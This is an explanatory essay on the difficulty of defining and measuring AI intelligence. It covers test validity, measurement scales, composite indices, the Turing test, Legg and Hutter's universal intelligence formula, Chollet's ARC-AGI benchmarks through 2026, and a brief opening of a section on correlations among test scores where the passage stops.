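# Why intelligence is hard to define, and whether the Stanford AI Index can track AI progress

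## What it takes to measure something like intelligence

Measuring artificial intelligence means expressing in numbers how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. This is hard because nobody can observe intelligence directly, and scholars do not agree on what the word means. Researchers have to measure something else, such as answers to questions or working pieces of software, and infer the rest. That inference has legal and commercial consequences. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks, meaning standard tests for AI systems, as indicators of how much systemic risk a model poses, and that developers of high-risk models have heavier duties. Companies use the same kind of test to decide where to spend money and what to train a model to do next. The public and legislators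 hear the results as claims, such as "it reasons like an expert". *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), recommends checking exactly what a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

### From a mark to a decision

Suppose a pupil answers 72 of 100 questions correctly on a school maths exam. The mark shows how the pupil did on those questions, but the teacher wants to know how good the pupil is at maths, and a college admissions officer wants to know whether the pupil will cope with an engineering course.

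Inferring a pupil's mathematical ability from an exam mark is one step, and it goes wrong if the pupil made lucky guesses, had seen the paper beforehand, or lost marks because the questions were in a second language. Predicting from that ability whether the pupil will cope with engineering is a further step. It can fail even when the mark reflects mathematical ability perfectly, because engineering also takes patience and a feel for materials.

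In the testing specialist Michael Kane's scheme, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, an examiner needs separate evidence for each of four inferences: from the pupil's answers to a score, from the score to how the pupil would do on all questions of that kind, from there to performance in the real setting, and finally to a decision.

There is evidence that exam results predict people's practical performance in certain fields. In the online essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Greg Burnham, who writes about AI benchmarks, warns that this prediction rests on correlations among humans that can't be assumed to hold in AI systems. A person who passes a hard exam has usually picked up many other skills along the way, but an AI system may not have.

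The further a claim goes beyond what a test measures, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The claim that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions is modest, because the two kinds of problem share techniques. The claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert needs far more support, because Olympiad results reveal little about common sense or adaptability. A flawed test is seldom worthless, because a result that is poor evidence for a large claim can still be decent evidence for a smaller one.

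### Constructs and operational definitions

A construct is something a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical ability or intelligence. An operational definition ties the construct to a procedure. For example, mathematical ability could be defined as the number of questions a pupil answers correctly on a particular paper in two hours without a calculator. This makes measurement possible, but the tester has to choose what to include where the term's ordinary meaning leaves it open. If the paper has no geometry questions, geometry is not part of mathematical ability under this definition.

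Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a four-level scheme from the social sciences to show where these choices enter. The top level is the broad concept, with all the meanings people give it. Researchers narrow it to an explicit definition and build an instrument, which includes the questions, the scoring rules and the method of adding up results. They then apply the instrument to get measurements. People without technical training can argue about the definition, but few of them know enough to argue about the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from concept to instrument, which leaves the definition implicit in the questions.

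Mathematical reasoning is one of their examples. MATH, a set of competition problems, starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A system could rank high on one and low on the other without any error in either test.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyses a third maths benchmark, GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems for language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text). The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the scoring rule is that the answer must exactly match the correct one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are more cautious about reading the scores as a sign of "logical reasoning", because the problems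 also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result. The repetition might be a second examiner marking the same scripts, which is the kind of consistency that *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) stresses for AI tests, or the same pupil sitting a fresh paper of the same sort. Some unreliability comes simply from the limited number of questions. If the questions are a random draw from a large stock, the standard error of a score is

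√(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the proportion correct and n the number of questions. For 72% on 100 questions this comes to about 4.5 percentage points. On 25 questions it would be 9. Two pupils with marks of 72 and 75 may well be equally good, and the same goes for two AI systems three points apart on a test of that length.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity. An exam consisting only of long division might rank pupils the same way every week and still leave out most of mathematics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the same possibility in AI benchmarks, whose scores can be perfectly repeatable even when their coverage is poor. The psychologist Samuel Messick called this fault construct under-representation. He also described the opposite fault, in which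 something outside the construct affects the score. For example, a maths exam written in ornate English partly measures reading, and a benchmark that accepts answers only in a rigid format partly measures the ability to follow formats.

Nobody can observe a pupil's mathematical ability directly, so the evidence for a test's validity is indirect. Testers check whether the questions cover the subject and whether the scores agree with those from other tests of the same construct. They also check that the scores do not correlate with irrelevant factors. Wallach and colleagues mention that, in some cases, language models' scores on maths benchmarks correlate with how often specific numbers occur in their training data, which ought to have no bearing on reasoning. Testers also check whether the scores predict later performance outside the test.

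The prevailing view is that all this evidence supports a particular interpretation of the scores, not the test itself. The same exam can be good evidence that a pupil knows school algebra but poor evidence that the pupil would make a good engineer. Salaudeen and colleagues share this view but acknowledge that some theorists reject it.

### The vocabulary of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Stanford HAI's *What are AI Benchmarks?* gives nearly the same definition. A benchmark is more like an exam than a ruler. A ruler measures length directly, whereas benchmarks measure abstract constructs that have no definite metric, a contrast drawn in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

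A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on a benchmark, used as a reference point. The choice of group affects how good a model's score looks, just as a pupil's mark of 72 can look strong beside the class average and weak beside the average of the school's maths teachers. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that comprehensive baselines are often impossible to obtain, and that researchers measure the existing ones inconsistently.

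A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. For saturation, Akhtar and colleagues require the top scores to be statistically indistinguishable and to be approaching the highest level that seems attainable. They test the first condition by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected error in that gap. They call it stagnation when top systems bunch together at a low level, because a new type of system may spread the scores out again.

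Reaching the human baseline is different from saturating a benchmark. If the baseline is 60, systems that score 70 and 90 have both passed it but are still easy to tell apart. Saturation isn't always bad either, because if the benchmark was valid, AI systems can now do the task it tests.

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, as if a student had seen the exam in advance. Bean and colleagues think this is likely to happen even when developers act in good faith. It probably happened with GSM8K, since models scored significantly lower on new problems of a similar kind. Even if no question leaks, a field that works for years to raise one score keeps the techniques that suit that benchmark, so scores drift upward for reasons that may not carry over to other tasks.

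### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Even when a test is reliable and valid, there is still the question of what arithmetic can meaningfully be done with its scores. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the classic treatment of this question in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely the numbers can be changed without changing what they represent.

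An ordinal scale gives only order, so any other set of numbers that keeps the order would work as well. Stevens's standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, and he put scales of intelligence in the same class. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is 3.5% higher.

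Stevens concluded from this that researchers should use only statistics that still hold when one legitimate set of numbers is replaced with another, a rule that *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates. The rule applies to the questions people ask about AI as follows.

| Question | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A better than B? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is progress speeding up? | No | Yes | Yes |
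| Is A twice as good as B? | No | No | Yes |

Exam marks are a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, since zero means none and 80 is twice as many as 40. But the teacher cares about mathematical ability, and the marks are safer to read as an ordinal measure of that.

The number of questions an exam has at each difficulty level can make the same learning look like slowing or accelerating progress. Suppose a pupil can solve everything up to level 4 in the first year, level 5 in the second and level 6 in the third, and the exam has 40 questions from levels 1 to 4. If it also has 20 questions at level 5 and 10 at level 6, the pupil's marks over the three years are 40, 60 and 70, and progress seems to be slowing. With 10 questions at level 5 and 20 at level 6, the marks are 40, 50 and 70, and progress seems to be speeding up.

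*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* applies this reasoning to FrontierMath. On a set of 300 problems, a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. The jump might reflect a real acceleration in mathematical skill, or the 60 problems might have been similar and all required one skill that had been missing. The curve looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires inspecting the problems.

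Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's rule. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, report that it drew criticism from the start and that nearly fifty years of controversy followed. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists routinely break the rule by averaging ordinal measurements, and often learn something useful. But the dispute is about which calculations to permit, and neither side's position implies that a rise from 40 marks to 80 is a doubling of mathematical ability.

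### Two meanings of "index"

People who want an overall view of AI often turn to an index, a word that can mean two things. One is a compendium, which gathers many measures without combining them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition of the Stanford AI Index, is a compendium. Its nine chapters range from research and technical performance to public opinion, and governments, companies and journalists around the world rely on it.

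A composite index combines several measures into one number, as statisticians do when they make a consumer price index from thousands of prices. Building one means choosing how to normalise, weight and combine the measures. Normalising puts them on a common scale, for instance by stating each score as a percentage of a human baseline. Weighting sets how much each measure counts. Combining turns the weighted measures into one figure, often with an ordinary average.

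A toy example shows how much these choices can matter. System A scores 90 on a maths test and 50 on a coding test. System B scores 68 and 70. The human baselines are 90 for maths and 70 for coding.

| How the index is built | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, equal weights, ordinary average | 70.0 | 69.0 | A |
| As above, but coding counts for 60% | 66.0 | 69.2 | B |
| Scores as a percentage of the human baseline, equal weights | 85.7 | 87.8 | B |
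| Raw scores, equal weights, geometric mean | 67.1 | 69.0 | B |

The ranking can change without any new information about either system. Moving a tenth of the total weight from maths to coding reverses it. Normalising by the human baseline also reverses it, because A's 50 in coding is well below what people score. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, has the same effect because it penalises uneven results more than an ordinary average does.

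The same can happen with real systems. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes one system that solves about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest tier, and another that solves 60% and 5%. It suggests that two of Google's models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, differ in roughly this way. The second system has the higher weighted average unless the hardest tier gets more than about 57% of the weight. Someone interested in routine calculation and someone interested in research mathematics could each defend a different ranking.

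Averaging also raises the question of scales again, because an average counts every point equally, wherever it is gained. Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. The same problem affects single benchmarks, because "percentage correct" is itself a composite index in which the designer gives every question equal weight, whether it takes a minute of arithmetic or a week of work.

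## Definitions of intelligence in words, tests and formulas

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have been defining intelligence for more than a century, but no definition has become standard. Some definitions describe intelligence in words, some replace it with a test, and one well-known definition is a mathematical formula. The choice matters for measuring AI because the same system can count as highly intelligent under one definition and barely intelligent under another.

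### What some 70 definitions share

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter accept that no definition is objectively correct, but they think many of them state the same idea in different words. The recurring features are that intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, relates to the agent's success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combine these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave out learning and understanding because an agent would need both to succeed in so many environments.

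The collection also contains disagreements that this wording doesn't show. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, which emphasizes skill, while the psychologist H. Woodrow emphasized learning by calling it "the capacity to acquire capacity". A chess master who has stopped improving does better under Minsky's definition than under Woodrow's.

Definitions also differ over whether behaviour is all that counts. The computer scientist David Fogel counted any system as intelligent if it adapts its behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined intelligence by an inner process, in which a person holds back an instinctive response, reworks it in imagination and then acts on the new version. Two people who behave identically could therefore differ in intelligence under Thurstone's definition but not under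 Fogel's.

Some definitions make sense only for humans. Anne Anastasi, an authority on psychological testing, described intelligence as the combination of abilities a person needs to survive and advance within a particular culture. That definition is hard to apply to a machine without first deciding which culture the machine belongs to. Other definitions in the collection use the terms "system" or "agent", which could mean anything from a fly to a computer program.

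Legg and Hutter take a position on each of these points. Their own definition measures intelligence by results, regardless of how the agent gets them. It treats learning as a means to success and applies to any agent. Several of the AI researchers in the collection had already proposed something similar. Psychologists who thought of intelligence as judgement or abstract thought would find less of their own view in it.

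In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring avoided the dispute by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Under this purely operational definition, nobody can ask whether the tests measure intelligence well, because the tests define it.

### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing also chose a procedure over a description. He considered the question of whether machines can think too vague, and proposed replacing it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. If judges cannot reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes.

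Some critics object that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, trace this objection to the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle. Block imagined a machine that looks up sensible replies in a gigantic table. Nobody could build it, but it is logically possible, and it would pass. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following written rules. To people outside, the room would seem to understand Chinese.

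Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care what goes on inside a machine as long as it performs well, and that they are not sure what "understanding" could mean if its absence made no measurable difference. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a capable machine, but it does not refute Block, who thought that intelligence depends on how someone arrives at an answer. Legg and Hutter admit that the same objection applies to any test that measures only outward behaviour, including nearly all AI benchmarks.

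A more common complaint is that an intelligent machine could still fail the Turing test. To pass, it needs a detailed model of human knowledge and habits, and it has to hide its strengths, for instance by making typing mistakes or pretending to be slow at arithmetic. The test therefore measures humanness as well as intelligence. It is also unreliable, because the result depends on the judges. Legg and Hutter mention a judge who decided that a human participant was a machine because no person would know so much about Shakespeare.

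Language models have since passed controlled versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it about 36% of the time. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, but it passed only with the persona instruction, which is strong evidence for the humanness objection.

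The programmer Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test that gives a score instead of a pass or fail. The better a program predicts the next character of a text, the fewer bits it needs to store the text, so compression measures how well the program has modelled the language and the world the text describes. According to Legg and Hutter, the best programs of 2007 needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can also use general knowledge and follow an argument, needed about 1. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could pass Turing's test, because it would know which replies a person is likely to give. Critics doubted that a good compressor would become a generally capable machine. They also pointed out that a young child knows a good deal about getting around in the world but would be little help in compressing an encyclopedia.

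### Tasks that stop counting

The AI effect is people's tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it. Legg and Hutter give the examples of memorisation and arithmetic, which once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence and still appear in some intelligence tests, although they are trivial for a computer. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of intelligence once brute-force search proved enough to play it well.

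This habit sometimes shifts the standard unfairly, but it can also be a reasonable response to evidence. Skill at chess, like exam results, tends to go with wider abilities in people but need not do so in machines. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. People had reason to stop treating chess as a mark of intelligence once they learned that a machine could play it well without wider abilities.

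But anyone can make this move after the fact, for any task. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability at all kinds of tasks, in an early version of GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026) remarks in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the two sides of the resulting dispute disagreed about whether the model's performance counted as AGI, and hardly about what the model had done. Evidence can settle such a question only if people fix the definition before seeing the results.

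### Universal intelligence as a formula

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence into mathematics. They describe every test as an exchange in which an agent acts and an environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

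The agent's universal intelligence is its total performance over all such environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for producing observations and rewards. It has to be computable, meaning that a computer program could simulate it.
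- V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a "reference machine", which is in effect a choice of programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit of complexity.
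- Σ adds up the results over all the environments, of which there are infinitely many.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because equal positive weights for infinitely many environments would add up to an infinite total. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which examiners would mark wrong.

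The formula ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in nearly every other environment. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and mostly repeats the best ones scores higher.

A toy case with only two environments shows how the sum works. On one reference machine, the first environment has a complexity of 3 bits and the second 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Agent B scores 0.5 in both. A's total is 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116, and B's is 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078. On another machine, the shortest programs for the same two environments are 5 and 3 bits long, so the weights swap.

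| Reference machine | Weights of the two environments | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexities of 3 and 5 bits | 1/8 and 1/32 | 0.116 | 0.078 | A |
| Complexities of 5 and 3 bits | 1/32 and 1/8 | 0.041 | 0.078 | B |

As in a composite index, the ranking depends on the weights, which here come from the choice of a programming language.

#### A quantity that no one can compute

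No procedure can calculate Υ exactly, because none can find the shortest program for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing whether each shorter one eventually gives the right output or runs forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this.

Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against the definition, which they compare with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, and statisticians check for as many regularities as they can, knowing they can't check for all of them. If the checks were the definition, a patterned sequence built to pass them all would count as random. Unlike Boring's definition, one that is separate from the test at least makes it possible to say what a test has missed.

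A practical test could approximate Υ by generating random programs as environments and weighting the agent's results by program length. The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has already built a usable related test, the C-Test. It consists of letter sequences whose complexity he calculated with a formula that also takes running time into account, which makes the complexity computable. The series "a, d, g, j", for example, has a complexity of 9. People have taken the test, with plausible results. Legg and Hutter criticize it because it requires only predictions, while an agent in the real world also has to act.

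#### The dependence on a reference machine

Some critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler ones more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those below it. An environment of exactly 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

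The more damaging problem, as the toy example shows, is that a ranking can depend on the choice of reference machine. Mathematicians had long known that changing the machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. This limit is reassuring for compressing data or predicting a sequence, because a fixed number of extra bits or errors matters less as the data grow. It protects a ranking much less, because a difference of a few bits can change the weights substantially. The two-bit change in the example multiplied one weight by four and divided the other by four.

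In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible Υ for a given reference machine. They proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different machine, and that any computable way of behaving, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They concluded that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

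One step of the proof uses a "dogmatic prior". For any rule of behaviour, one can construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of possibilities as long as the agent obeys the rule, but after a single deviation it gives no reward ever again. With one setting of the weights, an agent that has obeyed so far assigns a probability of about 91% to being in this environment. Its expected reward from deviating is then at most about 0.09, because it has only a 9% chance of getting any reward and the reward can't exceed 1. As long as the expected reward from obeying is above 0.1, the supposedly perfect agent obeys, so it never finds out whether deviating would really have ended its rewards.

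Defenders have proposed limiting the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine. They suggested allowing only simple machines and expected the differences among these to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter themselves call one of the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers accepting only machines that a short program can translate into a trusted machine, but notes that this only shifts the problem to choosing the trusted machine.

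Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the formula's dependence on the choice of machine could be seen as a strength, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, someone could choose a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs. This is a fair way to keep the formula as a family of measures, but it gives up the single universal scale that was the formula's main attraction.

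They also propose a way to narrow the choice of reference machine. They allow environments to punish as well as reward, and require the machine to give every environment the same complexity as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores zero, and one that seeks punishment scores below zero. The requirement is sensible but weak, since their proof shows how to convert any reference machine into a symmetric one. A machine that favours chess could meet it by also favouring reversed chess. Two years later, *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still described other properties for identifying a good machine as elusive.

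### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, sided with Woodrow in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can build the solution into a system in advance or give it enough practice to cover almost every case. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) relates this to psychologists' distinction between crystallised abilities, which are things already learned, and fluid abilities, which are for dealing with new problems.

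Chollet also gave a formula. Without the terms that average over tasks and courses of training, it comes down to a ratio for each task on which the system reaches a given level of skill:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Suppose three systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same mark. The first two start with priors of 0.2, but one needs 0.1 units of experience and the other needs 0.4. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives them ratios of 2 and 1. The third system's developers have built in most of the answer, so it has priors of 0.9, needs only 0.1 units of experience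 and has a ratio of 0.6.

Legg and Hutter had argued against including this kind of efficiency in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, nobody would use its smaller brain as a reason to call it more intelligent than the human. The example is a persuasive argument against counting computing power, but a weaker one against Chollet's ratio, which is about information. Legg and Hutter also noted that their own measure favours agents that learn quickly from little data.

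#### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Like Υ, Chollet's ratio is hard to calculate because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs. He therefore published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, meant to hold priors and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions that nearly all people have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each puzzle has its own rule.

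The test remained hard for AI systems for five years. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported that a public contest had raised the best score on hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5%, against a target of 85%. The same month, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.5% on another hidden set, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. By then ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contests, had conceded that many of the puzzles could be solved by trying huge numbers of candidate programs and gave little information about general intelligence. It also warned that the sets of puzzles might not be equally difficult for people, which makes scores from different sets hard to compare.

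ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with more complex rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best of that year's 15,154 contest entries scored 24%. The successful methods used refinement loops, in which a system writes a candidate solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The leading entries had also trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Commercial models, which were not bound by the contest's hardware limits, improved faster. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own software to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at a cost of less than $8 per puzzle.

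A year later, contest entries had overtaken that. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with a score of 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that three other teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model, four modest graphics processors and no internet connection. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs, and another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements in design and training. ARC Prize (2025) had maintained that AGI would need new ideas, but better versions of known methods were enough for this benchmark.

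ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore and work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that human testers can solve all of the games and that the test compares the number of actions a player takes with the number they took. This brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because each action is a piece of experience. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

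Part of that failure came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The official harness let a model keep notes between moves but discarded the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its staff were puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did badly on simple games. They tripled its score by letting it keep its reasoning and condense its history when it grew long. ARC Prize now reports results with its standard harness and with a "provider adapter" that allows both changes.

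| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, at 81.2%. That harness is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The adapter is probably the better guide to what a model can do, because it gives no hints about the games and only keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it. The best systems had gone from near zero to a perfect score in nine months.

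#### What the scores say about learning

The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence of quick learning within a game. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it worked by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules. The model had not seen these games before, so memorised answers can't explain the result. Frieder's contest system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, did not adjust the model's weights on the test games. It tried short series of actions and recorded which rules it had confirmed and which it had ruled out.

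The scores are much weaker evidence about the full ratio in Chollet's definition, because nobody has measured the denominator. Before taking the test, a language model has learned from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. It has often also trained on similar artificial puzzles or games, which make the format of a new puzzle familiar even though its rule is not. If that training counts toward the denominator as priors or experience, a system could beat people on every level and still be a less efficient learner than they are. Chollet and colleagues raised this worry after the 2025 contest, warning of overfitting that depends on how well a model's knowledge covers the type of task.

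One result from 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Since the model had no broad knowledge to draw on, this might be an example of the efficient learning Chollet was looking for. It might equally mean that a narrow puzzle-solver can score about a third on a test of general ability.

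ARC Prize treats cost as another sign of efficiency. Its *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, because it views intelligence as including the ability to solve problems with few resources. But this cost depends on chips, electricity and company pricing as well as on the system. It also excludes the cost of training, when the system gets most of its experience.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. This pattern of new versions resembles the AI effect, except that ARC Prize announced it in advance. ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It has kept this definition while changing the tests, so a perfect score on one version closes one gap but does not show that none are left.

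### What each definition settles by choice

Whether Block's imaginary look-up table is intelligent depends on the definition, and no further fact about the table would settle the question. Suppose it is large enough to hold a good response for every situation, including conversations, games and scientific problems. It would pass Turing's test. It would also get a very high Υ, and Legg and Hutter accept that it would then deserve to be called intelligent. Under Chollet's definition it would score close to zero, because it started with all of its skill and has learned nothing.

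Definitions of intelligence also disagree about real systems. Aguilera Briones checked whether several families of definitions support the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Chollet's definition and those based on lists of human abilities did not, and economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the exercise is an illustration rather than an independent test. It also relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. Repeating it today would require deciding whether a model's training counts as experience, which could change the verdict.

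Aguilera Briones thinks that more capable systems will not end such disputes, because calling something intelligent is partly description and partly praise. Each definition depends on someone's choice, which supports this view. Turing let human judges decide what counts as a convincing reply. Legg and Hutter removed the judges, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, which determines which environments matter most. Chollet chose humans as the standard. His puzzles assume basic knowledge that people share, and ARC Prize sets its target by what people can learn. The most useful choice depends on what the user wants to know. A company that needs help with tax returns can judge a system by its skill at preparing them, however it acquired that skill. If the company expects the tax code to be rewritten every year, it has more reason to care how quickly the system learns.

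## What correlations among test scores show

Psychologists have tried to avoid disputes over definitions by giving people many tests and studying how the scores correlate. Researchers now apply the same statistics to AI systems, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The results still depend on which tests and test-takers the researchers choose.

### The general factor in people

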